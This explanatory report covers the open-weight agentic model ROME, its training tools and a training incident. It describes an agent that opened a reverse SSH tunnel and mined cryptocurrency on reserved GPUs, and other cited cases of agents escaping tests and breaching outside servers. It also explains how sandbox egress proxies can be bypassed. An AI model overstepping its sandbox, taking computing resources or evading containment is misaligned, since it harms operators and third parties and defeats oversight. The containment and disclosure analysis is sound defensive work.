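# Releasing open-weight agentic models and their training ecosystems: safety, correction and disclosure

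## What a company releases when it opens an agentic model

ROME is an agentic language model, which means it works through a task in many steps by calling tools and running code. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, announced it on 1 January 2026 along with much of the software used to train it. During training, the agent had opened an unauthorised network tunnel to an outside address and mined cryptocurrency on the company's processors.

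A company that opens an agentic model can release only the weights (the billions of numbers set during training), or it can also release the training code, the sandbox software, the tasks and the records of past attempts. This choice affects what outsiders can check, repair or misuse, and the company cannot take back anything it releases.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot replies to a message with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agentic model also produces only text, but the program around it, called the agent framework, treats certain passages as commands, runs them and returns the output to the model, which uses it to choose its next step. A chatbot asked to fix a bug proposes a patch, whereas an agent searches the repository, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if it gets an error. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on ROME,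 calls this kind of work "agentic crafting" and extends the term beyond programming to tasks such as travel planning.

Mistakes can do more harm in this arrangement, because a wrong command may delete a file before anyone notices, while a chatbot's wrong sentence has no effect until somebody believes it. How much an agent can do without asking depends on the framework's settings rather than the model's weights, so two people can run the same weights at very different levels of risk. iFlow CLI, the framework for ROME, offered four settings: a default in which the model has no permissions, a mode in which it plans before acting, a mode that allows only changes to files, and a "yolo" mode that allows any operation.

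### One round of reinforcement learning

By volume, most of ROME's training was imitation. Wang and colleagues took an existing Qwen3-MoE model and trained it further on roughly 800 billion tokens (word fragments) of code, reasoning text and synthetic agent behaviour, then on about a million worked examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the score determines how the weights change. Because this method doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a correct solution, the model can arrive at methods it was never shown, including unwanted ones.

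A task in this setting is a package. It holds a written instruction, a recipe for building the computing environment, and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the result works. One round then goes roughly like this:

1. ROLL, the training framework, requests an environment. ROCK, the sandbox manager, builds one from the recipe and starts it.
2. iFlow CLI assembles the model's input from the instruction and the history so far. A proxy inside ROCK intercepts the request and forwards it to the copy of the model that ROLL is running.
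3. The model produces some reasoning and a tool call. The command runs in the sandbox, and its output becomes the next observation. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends, which leaves a trajectory of alternating actions and observations.
4. Only now does the system upload the tests, so that the agent cannot tailor its work to them. The trajectory earns a positive reward if the result passes every one.
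5. ROLL uses the trajectory and its reward to adjust the weights, copies the new weights to the machines that generate attempts, and starts again.

The adjustment in step 5 raises a difficulty. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end gives little hint as to which of them mattered. The team's algorithm, IPA (Interaction-Perceptive Agentic Policy Optimization), cuts the trajectory into chunks, each of which runs from one exchange with the environment to the next and usually ends in a tool call. Every token in chunk *k* gets the same weight in the update:

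*G*ₖ = *γ*^Δ × *R*_final

Here *R*_final is the reward for the whole attempt, *γ* is a discount factor no greater than 1, and Δ is the number of chunks between chunk *k* and the end. If *γ* were 0.99, for example, a chunk twenty places from the end would keep 82% of the reward. If the same discount were applied per token, a token a thousand places from the end would keep about 0.004%, too little to learn from. For tasks that the agent almost always fails, the team also starts attempts partway through a known successful trajectory, so that at least some of them succeed.

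Wang and colleagues define a reward that depends only on the tests. An attempt that passes them and also contacts an outside server receives the same reward as one that passes without doing so, unless a separate check discards the trajectory.

### The parts of the ecosystem

The team calls the whole apparatus the Agentic Learning Ecosystem. *ROLL*, Alibaba's repository for the training framework, credits the work to Taotian Future Living Lab and the Alibaba AI Engine Team. ROLL splits each round among specialised processes that generate text, handle environments, compute rewards and update weights, and each process can run on its own hardware. Generating attempts is the slow part (Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that puts it at about 70% of the total cost), so ROLL lets it overlap with the weight updates. An attempt may therefore come from slightly older weights than the ones it helps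 to change, and ROLL discards any that are too many versions behind. Alibaba lists more than a dozen projects besides ROME that use ROLL, including search ranking for its shops and video generation.

Alibaba's *Overview* of ROCK describes a tool for creating, running and destroying sandboxed environments that in principle works with any training framework. According to *Let It Flow*, a central service assigns sandboxes to machines, a worker process on each machine runs them, and a small proxy called Rocklet carries messages between agent and sandbox. Rocklet also enforces egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a sandbox may contact. Each task gets its own sandbox, so an agent that crashes or damages its files should not affect the others. The system can scale to tens of thousands of environments at once.

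iFlow CLI does more than relay commands. It compresses the history when that grows too long, keeps a to-do file as memory between sessions, and can warn about or block destructive commands. The same program served users in production, and the team wanted it that way: an agent does worse in use if its framework manages the history differently from the one in training. This also means that ROME's behaviour, good or bad, is partly the behaviour of iFlow CLI.

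The remaining part is the training data. The team collected about a million code repositories from GitHub and reduced them to 100 billion tokens of text. Other agents then turned bug reports and code changes into runnable tasks, checked that each task was solvable, and recorded a range of models attempting them. This produced 76,000 tasks and trajectories in total. Some of the imitation data came from stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude and a Qwen3 model sixteen times ROME's size. For reinforcement learning, the team started with about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. After the training incident, it added scenarios with hidden security traps, paired with example trajectories that avoid them.

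### Size and scores

ROME has 30 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, so only part of the network, about 3 billion parameters, is active for any one token. It needs the memory of a 30-billion-parameter model, but the computation it does per token is closer to that of a 3-billion one. *ROME-30B-A3B*, FutureLivingLab's model card (the page that describes a model on the site where people download it), leads with two results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ROME solved 57.40%, against 46.33% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model of the same size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, ROME scored 24.72% against Qwen's 13.48%, or about 22 tasks against 12. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs and ran the terminal tests through the iFlow CLI framework, so the scores reflect the model and framework together.

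They also built a harder test, Terminal-Bench Pro, with 200 public tasks and 200 private ones. All thirteen models in their comparison did worse on the private half, which suggests that its tasks are harder. ROME's score dropped the most, from 40.50% to 21.50%. It beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, on the public tasks but trailed it by six points on the private ones. One possible reason is that the public tasks resemble ROME's training tasks more closely, but an outsider would need the training tasks to check.

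These scores are from the end of 2025, and open agents have improved a lot since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that is a later version of the test, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. ROME is worth studying for what its makers published about it, though nobody would now choose it for its performance.

### What the team published

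| Part | Status | Terms and details |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | On Hugging Face |
| Training framework (ROLL) | Public source code | Apache 2.0 |
| Sandbox manager (ROCK) | Public, as open source | Documentation and an installable package |
| Agent framework (iFlow CLI) | Public as a finished program; source code apparently not | README names the MIT licence |
| Evaluation tasks (Terminal-Bench Pro) | 200 of 400 public | Apache 2.0; the team runs the private half on request |
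| Training tasks and trajectories | No public link | Summary figures in the technical report |
| Safety data and attack scenarios | No public link | Description in the technical report |
| Incident logs | No public link | A narrative account in the technical report |

The releases in the top half of the table are generous by the standards of the field. ROLL's code is complete enough that other groups train with it, PyPI's *ROCK* page offers the sandbox manager as a Python package, and *Terminal-Bench Pro* lets anyone run half of the team's benchmark. ROLL and the benchmark are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the notices. A licence on code does not cover weights, so a company that wants to build on ROME has to check the terms on the model card.

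iFlow CLI is the awkward case. The README that Pkg Stats' *iFlow CLI* page reproduces calls the program open source and sets out its TypeScript source files directory by directory. According to the same README, however, the package that users install contains only the finished bundle. A fork of iFlow's public repository from March 2026 contains nothing but shell script, and SourceForge's *iFlow CLI* mirror gives the language as Ruby. Neither lists TypeScript. Most likely iFlow distributed the program and kept the source, though a fork and a mirror are indirect evidence. The distinction has become practical, since iFlow announced that it would shut the program down in April 2026.

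Neither ROME's technical report nor its model card links to the 2,000 reinforcement learning tasks, the trajectories, the safety scenarios, or the firewall and training logs from the incident. The reason cannot be a lack of hosting, since Hugging Face's *Datasets* page lists more than 1.1 million datasets and has filters for agent traces and reinforcement learning environments. The team may have had good reasons to withhold some of the data, since logs can contain internal addresses and attack scenarios can help attackers. But without it, outsiders can run ROME, retrain it, and even rebuild something like the system that produced it, yet cannot examine the attempts in which it misbehaved.

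### Open weights and open source

Wang and colleagues call ROME open-source. Most developers use the term this loosely, which makes it hard to tell what can be checked. With open weights, people can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. The Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open source requires enough information for others to study and reproduce how the model was made, including an account of the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe this definition requires. As an example of the stricter kind, Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together.

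ROME falls somewhere between a weights-only release and a fully open one. Its team released far more of the training tools than a developer who posts only the weights, but about as little of the data. Someone with ROLL, ROCK and their own tasks can train a new agent by the same method, but they cannot reproduce ROME or establish whether trajectories from the incident were in its training data.

### Who handles the model afterwards

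The developer trains the model and decides what to release. ROME's developer was the joint team that published as FutureLivingLab. The team started from Qwen3, so it passed on whatever behaviors and flaws came with that model.

Hosts store a model or run it for others. A model hub such as Hugging Face mainly stores: it keeps the files and the model card and hands out copies. Other hosts run the model on their own machines and sell access to it. In June 2026 no such provider on Hugging Face offered ROME, and the hub counted 62 downloads over the previous month, so the people using it were few and ran it themselves. (The count misses any copy that changed hands elsewhere.)

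Users can fine-tune a released model, which means training it further for their own purposes, or quantise it, which means converting its weights to lower precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Both processes produce a derivative, a separate model with its own files. FutureLivingLab's page listed seven quantised versions of ROME. Changing the original files does not change any of these versions.

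The deployer puts the model to use, chooses the framework and sets the permissions. Wang and colleagues report that ROME ran in production inside iFlow CLI, so at first the developer and deployer worked closely, and one group could change the weights, framework and permissions together. Once the weights are open, different parties can control each of these. Regulators then have to decide who should bear a legal duty when one company trained the agent, an outsider altered it and someone else gave it permission to run any command.

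## Containing agent training and tracing an incident

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall raised a burst of alerts about the ROME team's training servers. Some were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team's paper, *Let It Flow*, describes the incident in about a page of a section on safety data, but doesn't give the date, the number of alerts or any log excerpts. The press reports that followed in March 2026 are based on that account.

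### How the team traced the traffic

The team first assumed an ordinary security problem, either a break-in or misconfigured rules for outbound traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times and in several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system records and reinforcement learning traces, and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic. It had not been prompted to take these actions and did not need them to complete its tasks.

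The logs are better evidence than the timestamps. ROCK runs so many sandboxes at once that an alert at almost any time will coincide with some agent's command. If a thousand episodes are under way, the alert coincides with all of them, and an investigator can identify the right one only by knowing which sandbox opened the connection. The team refers to "specific episodes", which suggests that it could identify them, but it doesn't explain how.

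In the most serious event, the agent opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud instance (a rented virtual server) to an outside address. SSH is the standard encrypted connection for controlling a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block strangers from connecting inward but are more lenient about outward connections. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the firewall connects out, and whoever controls the outside machine can then send traffic back through that connection, bypassing the rules on inbound connections. The team doesn't identify the owner of the address or describe what was sent through the tunnel.

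The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs) reserved for the team's work, which took computing power away from training and made training more expensive. The team gives no wallet address, amount or duration.

It is unclear how the agent reached those GPUs. Its commands were supposed to run in a sandbox, while the model runs on GPUs elsewhere in the cluster. The example sandbox in Alibaba's instructions on PyPI requests memory and two CPU cores but no GPU. Perhaps some sandboxes had GPUs for machine learning tasks, or perhaps the agent's code was running outside its sandbox. The team's phrase "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" fits both explanations, but the first would call for changing a setting and the second for fixing the sandbox itself.

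It is also unclear which model was responsible. In this passage the team writes of "the agent" without naming ROME. The team links the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but the passage begins with generating trajectories from tasks. At that stage, the team was running many models to record examples. It also used the resulting safety data in supervised training, which comes before reinforcement learning in its pipeline. So the agent may have been an early version of ROME or one of the models that supplied ROME's examples. In the second case, the published weights would carry the behaviour only if ROME learned it from those examples.

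### The team's categories and its new data

The team pooled the logs from its whole dataset and sorted the problems it found into three groups:

- Safety and security covers harmful actions, whether the agent starts them unprompted or malicious input provokes them.
- Controllability means staying within human limits throughout a long task, and doing nothing irreversible without permission.
- Trustworthiness means that people can follow and audit the agent's work. It rules out invented facts, hidden side aims and tampering with logs.

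The groups overlap. Mining on someone else's processors is both harmful and a breach of limits, and hiding it would also have been a failure of trustworthiness, though the team reports no attempt at concealment. The team mentions a statistical analysis but publishes no figures from it, so outsiders can't tell whether the tunnel was one of a handful of events or thousands.

The team then collected, bought and synthesised risky scenarios, and built a red-teaming system (software that simulates an attacker) to plant them in ordinary tasks. The system could change the prompt, add a malicious file or vulnerable dependency to the repository, or give the agent a deceptive description of a tool. In the team's example, an agent editing code is nudged to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team paired the scenarios with safe "golden" trajectories for later training.

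The team's response doesn't quite fit its diagnosis. The team says the agent tunnelled and mined without provocation, yet every scenario it describes includes a provocation. The team also describes no reward penalty for breaking a network rule and no change to the sandbox or firewall settings. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that the researchers had tightened ROME's restrictions, but the technical report documents only the new training data.

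### Can the reward explain it?

The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action is a means to an end, while a side effect serves no end. AI safety researchers have long argued that acquiring money or computing power would be a useful means to almost any end. Attempts that included mining should have passed their tests more often than other attempts if mining was a means, and equally often if it was a side effect.

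A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that one number, *θ*, sets the probability *p* that the agent takes some extra action during an attempt, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*). Training scores only the final result: *R* is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. REINFORCE, the basic method from which the team developed its own, then changes *θ* after each attempt in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) × (*a* − *p*)

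Here *a* is 1 if the attempt included the action and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the baseline, the average reward across attempts. Say the agent takes the action in 10 of every 100 attempts, and attempts without it pass half the time. The table compares an action that has no effect on passing with one that raises the pass rate to 70%.

| Case | Attempts | Passes: number × push | Failures: number × push | Total push on *θ* |
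|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (*b* = 0.50) | 10 with the action | 5 × (+0.45) | 5 × (−0.45) | 0 |
| | 90 without | 45 × (−0.05) | 45 × (+0.05) | 0 |
| Helpful (*b* = 0.52) | 10 with the action | 7 × (+0.432) | 3 × (−0.468) | +1.62 |
| | 90 without | 45 × (−0.048) | 45 × (+0.052) | +0.18 |

The pushes sum to zero for the action with no effect and to +1.80 for the helpful action, or 0.018 per attempt. In general, the expected push per attempt is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the pass rates with and without the action. If each update moves *θ* by this average, the helpful action rises from 10% to 10.16% of attempts after one update and reaches 50% after about 67 updates.

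The push on the useless action is zero only on average, and a single batch can differ by chance. With ten attempts at even odds, seven or more will pass about 17% of the time, and the useless action then gets a push upwards. Over many batches such pushes tend to cancel, though the action's frequency can drift for a while. (A baseline reduces this noise but doesn't affect the average. The equations in *Let It Flow* don't include one.) A zero push also doesn't remove the action. If the agent already mined occasionally before reinforcement learning began, a reward based only on tests would leave it mining about as often.

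Rare actions also become more common slowly, even if they help. The helpful action in this example would need about 50,000 updates to go from one attempt in 10,000 to half of all attempts. These counts are only illustrative, because a real network has billions of parameters and can apply a habit from one situation to another. Still, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, so the team's explanation doesn't explain how the first tunnel came about.

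### What chunk-level credit changes

IPA discounts the final reward for each chunk between an action and the end. With *γ* at 0.99, the helpful action's push of 0.018 falls to about 0.015 if the action comes 20 chunks before the end, and to about 0.002 if it comes 200 chunks before. An action that doesn't affect passing still gets an expected push of zero, as long as it doesn't add a chunk.

If mining does take up a chunk, the discount discourages it. Suppose the agent stops to start a mining program and then returns to a task with 21 chunks left. The decision to mine is then 21 chunks from the end, whereas continuing the task would have put the same decision 20 chunks from the end. At a pass rate of one half, the expected push on mining is tiny but negative, about −0.0004 per attempt. The team notes that the discount suppresses early, ineffective steps and shortens trajectories. Its algorithm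 should therefore have slightly discouraged pointless detours, which makes it harder to blame the reward for the mining.

Other parts of IPA, however, can reinforce unwanted actions. If a single command both installs a needed package and opens a connection, training reinforces both because they are in the same chunk. When the team starts the agent partway through a successful trajectory, which may come from a teacher model, it also trains the agent to imitate the steps it skipped. For those steps, there are no attempts without the action to offset the reinforcement, so an unwanted command would become more likely each time the team reused the trajectory, whether or not the command had helped.

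The explanation holds if the tunnel or the mining raised the pass rate, or if the agent copied these actions from examples. The team could check the first possibility by comparing pass rates in affected and unaffected attempts at the same tasks, but it has published no such comparison. Since the team also writes that the tasks didn't require these actions, "side effect" seems to be the better supported half of its phrase.

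### Rival explanations

Four accounts fit the published facts to some degree, and different logs would favour each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Someone with access to the servers, from outside or inside, did it | The traffic continues when no agent is running; no agent command started the process; unexplained logins |
| A task or software package contained something malicious | The events cluster on a few tasks or packages; other models trigger them too; the agent's own command looks harmless |
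| The model copied its training examples | Similar commands appear in the teacher trajectories or code corpus; the model produces them before reinforcement learning starts |
| Reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour | It becomes more frequent with each version of the weights; affected attempts pass more often |

According to the team's reading of the logs, the agent's own tool calls led to the traffic, which counts against the first account. The tunnel is still odd, because a reverse tunnel is useful to whoever controls the machine at the other end, and the team doesn't suggest that the agent had a machine of its own outside. Criminals who take over a cloud server also often set up both remote access and mining. None of this shows that an outsider was involved, but it makes the identity of the outside address's owner one of the most useful facts the team left out.

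Malicious material in a task would explain the tunnel better, and would be compatible with what the team found. The team's tasks came from public repositories and from terminal sessions on developer forums. Suppose an agent installs a package that contains a hidden mining program. The log would show the agent starting the tool call that led to the traffic, as the team reports, even though the model had only typed an ordinary install command. The team's review agent checked that tasks were solvable and tests sound, but *Let It Flow* doesn't mention a scan for malicious code at that point. The exact text of the commands would show whether the model wrote a tunnel command itself, which is quite different from installing a bad package.

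The model could also plausibly have been imitating its training data. It was trained on a large amount of public code, in which tunnels and mining scripts are fairly common, and on about 300 billion tokens of behaviour from stronger models. Live Science also suggested that ROME's training data may have covered mining. The team filtered its examples, but mostly for failed tests, loops and redundant steps, and human experts checked only a sample for safety.

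The team noticed no clear pattern in when the violations occurred. This is evidence against the last account, because the alerts should have become more frequent as training went on if reinforcement learning had been steadily strengthening the behaviour. The evidence is weak, since the team gives no counts and may have meant only that the violations followed no pattern by time of day.

### Claims about motive

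Several news outlets gave ROME a motive that doesn't appear in *Let It Flow*. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. Gadget Review, in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining*, wrote that the agent had worked out that more computing power meant better performance. The paper quotes no reasoning by the agent about money or hardware, and it doesn't claim that the agent could have spent what it mined. The computing-power explanation also doesn't make sense, because mining uses processors that the agent would otherwise have had for its work.

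Live Science rightly denied that ROME had made a conscious choice, but then described mining as a route to a high score. The team hasn't shown that mining correlated with higher scores. The article also claimed that the behaviour didn't appear during training, but the traffic came from the training servers while agents were working on tasks. The team's point was that its training curves gave no warning.

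Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) followed the technical report more closely in its text than in its headline, though it introduced the story with the idea that cryptocurrency could let agents set up their own businesses. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* stayed closest to the team's wording and attributed the explanation to the researchers. All of these news reports treat the agent as ROME, a reasonable reading that the team never states.

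### ROCK's network controls

The technical report gives two descriptions of the network that are hard to reconcile, and the team never discusses them together. In the infrastructure chapter, ROCK gives every sandbox its own network policy, which its proxy, Rocklet, enforces, to limit the damage from a misbehaving agent. In the data chapter, an agent connects to an outside address and uses the connection.

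The egress settings in force during the incident are unknown. Rocklet's egress rules may have been switched off or too permissive, or the team may have added them afterwards. The traffic may also have taken a route that Rocklet didn't control. The team first suspected a mistake in the egress settings. It later found that the agent had started the traffic, but this doesn't rule out a mistake, because an agent can only use a tunnel that the network lets through.

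A proxy controls only the traffic that passes through it, and programs in a ROCK sandbox may have another route to the internet. ROCK runs its sandboxes as Docker containers, which are isolated processes that share the host machine's operating system. According to Docker's manual, a new container joins a "bridge" network unless the user chooses something else, and containers on a bridge can normally reach the internet through the host. Unless ROCK overrides this default or a firewall on the host blocks the traffic, a program in the sandbox can bypass the proxy and connect directly. The traffic would leave under the host's address, which would also explain why the alerts pointed to training servers and not to individual sandboxes.

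Alibaba's current instructions don't resolve the question. On the PyPI page for version 1.5.0, Alibaba describes Rocklet as supporting access to outside internet services and doesn't mention restricting it. The sample code for starting a sandbox sets no network rule. Users who install ROCK with pip have to make sure the sandbox has network access so it can fetch its dependencies. Someone who follows these instructions on an ordinary machine will probably get sandboxes with open outbound access, and should test for it.

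Version 1.3.0 (March 2026) added support for Kata, which runs each container inside a small virtual machine. This makes it harder for code to break out into the host, but a program inside the virtual machine can still open outside connections. Alibaba's summaries of versions 1.2.5 and 1.3.0 mention no new egress rule, and its list of later versions gives only their numbers and a link to the release notes.

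Other sandbox makers document their defaults more clearly, and the defaults differ. NVIDIA's OpenShell blocks every outbound connection that its policy doesn't list, according to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default*. NodeOps' *Egress* describes a sandbox that can reach any address until the user lists a permitted destination, after which the host drops traffic to all others. Both designs can be safe, but the second depends on the user remembering to add a rule before running an agent.

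Alibaba sells a separate service, Agent Sandbox, with stricter network controls than ROCK, which it releases for free. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Sandbox network planning and scaling* treats sandboxes as untrusted by default and recommends separate virtual switches and security groups so that they can't reach internal components or other customers. Alibaba Cloud's *Enhanced egress traffic for ACS Agent Sandbox*, last updated in June 2026, adds rules for particular domains and web addresses. People who download ROCK have to provide equivalent protection themselves.

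### Checks before a first run

Anyone adopting a published training ecosystem should block all outbound traffic by default and allow only what the tasks need. They should enforce the block outside the sandbox, at a point the agent can't change. Reinforcement learning may need very little access. The team dropped tasks that depended on unreliable outside services, so most of the remaining 2,000 could perhaps have run without the internet. Building the tasks requires downloading packages, but a local copy of the package registry can supply them. An allowlist that includes public registries and code hosts still lets malicious packages in, and may let data out.

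The adopter should then test the block from inside a sandbox by trying to reach an outside machine by name and by IP address, a server on the internal network, a neighbouring sandbox, and ROCK's own management service, which listens on port 8080 of the local machine by default. Each attempt should fail and appear in the firewall's log.

The sandbox should hold no credentials that work anywhere else. ROCK mounts the user's project folder and Python environment, so the agent may be able to read a key left in that folder. Cloud servers often have a metadata service that gives temporary credentials to any program that requests them, so the sandbox must not be able to reach it. If a task needs a password or access token, the adopter can create one for that task alone, with narrow permissions and an early expiry.

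Theft of computing power is easy to miss in a system like ROLL. The software moves GPUs back and forth between generating attempts and updating weights, and many GPUs sit partly idle while the last few long attempts finish. Total use rises and falls even in normal training, so a graph of it might not reveal a mining program. The adopter should give GPU access only to sandboxes that need it. The adopter also needs to know which process used each GPU and for how long, and to compare the total with what the training job should have used. If 64 GPUs were busy for a combined 1,500 GPU-hours in a day and the job accounts for only 1,350, somebody should find out what used the other 150.

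Alerts have to come from outside the training software. In Alibaba's case, the reward and training curves showed nothing, and the firewall caught the traffic because it had no connection to the task. The firewall's log should record the source sandbox, destination, time and volume of each connection, and the training system should record the model version and exact commands in each trajectory, on synchronised clocks. The training system should also keep rejected trajectories. ROLL's pipeline discards those with tool failures or repeated illegal calls because their rewards are unreliable, so it could easily discard one containing a blocked attempt to open a tunnel.

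Finally, before a run starts, the adopter needs a written rule for stopping it. The violations at Alibaba recurred across several runs, so the first alerts evidently didn't end them. A workable rule names the events that stop a run, such as any successful connection to an unlisted address, and a person on duty who can stop it without asking the training team. That person should freeze the sandbox and copy its contents before shutting it down, since investigators can't tell from a deleted sandbox whether the model wrote a command or a package ran it.

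Stopping the sandbox doesn't undo a weight update if the trajectory has already been used in training. ROLL generates new attempts while it trains on earlier ones, so an update may happen before anyone has read the alert. Completed trajectories wait in a buffer before training, and the adopter can hold them there until the firewall log for the same period has been checked and shows no violations. If this would slow training too much, the adopter can instead save the weights often and return to the last version saved before the violation.

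## Disclosing a training incident

A developer that has traced an incident to its own agent has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. The ROME team's only public account is a passage in its technical report, so the owner of a server that the agent may have reached got the same information as any other reader. After a security breach, companies usually notify the people at risk before they tell everyone else.

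### Whom to tell, and what they need

Four groups should receive information about a training incident. Outsiders whose systems the agent reached need times, addresses and a list of any stolen credentials, within hours if possible, because the harm may be continuing. Regulators need whatever the law requires. Other users of the same training software need to know which settings failed and how to fix them. The public, including anyone thinking of downloading the model, needs to know what the agent did and how well the developer has tested the correction.

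The best-documented example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. By then it had reported the break-in to the police and had checked the public models and datasets for tampering, finding none. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected customers directly.

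According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights on an internal package server by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw by 8 July, before the main attack on Hugging Face. Later in July, Willison (2026) pointed to JFrog release notes that credited OpenAI with eight numbered vulnerabilities, so any company running Artifactory could see that it needed the update.

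For ROME, it is harder to say which outsider to tell. The owner of the address at the far end of the tunnel may have been a criminal behind the mining or an uninvolved person with a badly secured server. An uninvolved owner deserves a warning, but warning a criminal would give them time to destroy evidence. A sensible first call would be to the police or the company that hosts the address. The technical report doesn't mention notifying anyone.

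A developer knows little in the first few days, so an early disclosure can't include much detail. Hugging Face therefore published twice. Its first notice was short and listed what the company didn't yet know, including which model the attacker had used. The full reconstruction followed on 27 July and, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gave times to the minute and quoted commands verbatim. Hugging Face still had to correct its account. Fortune (2026) reported that it had added a clarification that Modal, a cloud company, hadn't been hacked. The agents had come in through a page that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured.

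### How ROME's incident became public

The ROME team posted its technical report on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science, and revised it in January, according to The Block. Neither article establishes whether the first version described the incident. Readers can check by comparing the versions, since the preprint server keeps old ones. Without that comparison, the date of disclosure is uncertain by up to a month.

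Few people noticed the passage at first. It is about fifteen pages in, and the abstract doesn't mention it. In the week of 8 March 2026, Alexander Long, who runs an AI research firm called Pluralis, drew attention to it on X, calling it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report". Press coverage followed, five to ten weeks after the team published the passage. The Block asked Alibaba and the lead author for comment and got no immediate reply.

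The team could have left the incident out, but it wrote frankly about its alarm and asked other researchers to pay attention to the problem, so "buried" is a little unfair. Still, a technical report is a poor way to warn users, because they read ROCK's installation page or ROME's model card.

As of June 2026, ROME's model card did not mention the incident. Under the heading "Production-Grade Safety", FutureLivingLab describes ROME as "rigorously aligned and red-teamed" against unauthorised access and unsafe tool use. The claim has some basis, since the technical report describes red-teaming, but someone who reads only the card would not learn that an agent in the same project had opened a tunnel out of Alibaba's network. Adding a sentence and a link to the card would have been enough to disclose this.

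The technical report leaves out most of what an outsider would need in order to act on it:

| Missing information | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Dates of the first alert, the diagnosis and the last violation | How long the behaviour went on after the team knew |
| Number of affected episodes, and the total number | Whether to expect it once in a hundred attempts or once in a million |
| Name and version of the model | Whether the published weights are closely related to the agent that did it |
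| Sandbox and firewall settings | Whether other ROCK users are at risk |
| Commands and log excerpts | Whether the model wrote the tunnel command or installed a malicious package |
| Outside address, and any notices sent | Whether anyone else suffered harm |
| A test of the fix | Whether the new training data worked |

The last item matters most to anyone who wants to run ROME. The team could have given the old and new weights the same tasks in a sealed sandbox and counted the runs in which each tried to connect out. Suppose the old weights tried this in 1% of runs. If the new weights completed 300 runs without trying, that would be fairly good evidence of improvement, because a model with an unchanged rate would do so only about 5% of the time.

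OpenAI published a rough equivalent. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during the same evaluation. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This is the company's own measurement, and it concerns the model's surroundings more than its weights, but it gives readers a claim they can question.

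### How long other developers took

OpenAI's timeline puts the break-in to Hugging Face's servers on 11 and 12 July, while Hugging Face's own log runs from 9 to 13 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents. OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face the next day and had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July, which was quick. But in late May, one of its internal teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of those sightings. OpenAI now concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. This also shows a weakness in any deadline that runs from "discovery", since a company can dispute whose discovery counts.

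OpenAI was much slower to disclose that its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. SiliconANGLE dates the first successful post to 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the posts, and on 21 June visitors from OpenAI's network started browsing the site. The editing stopped the next day, but the public didn't hear about it until September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a research finding and Hugging Face as a security incident.

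Some incidents remain in the logs for months before anyone finds them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an OpenAI model that uploaded a file to a public hosting site in October 2025 so it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI discovered what appears to be the same case on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it on 16 September.

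In late September, OpenAI handled at least one incident faster. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot by hiding its request in a DNS query, a message used to look up an internet address. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that OpenAI published the case that Friday.

Two further cases involved outside organisations. OpenAI's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company told the government on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

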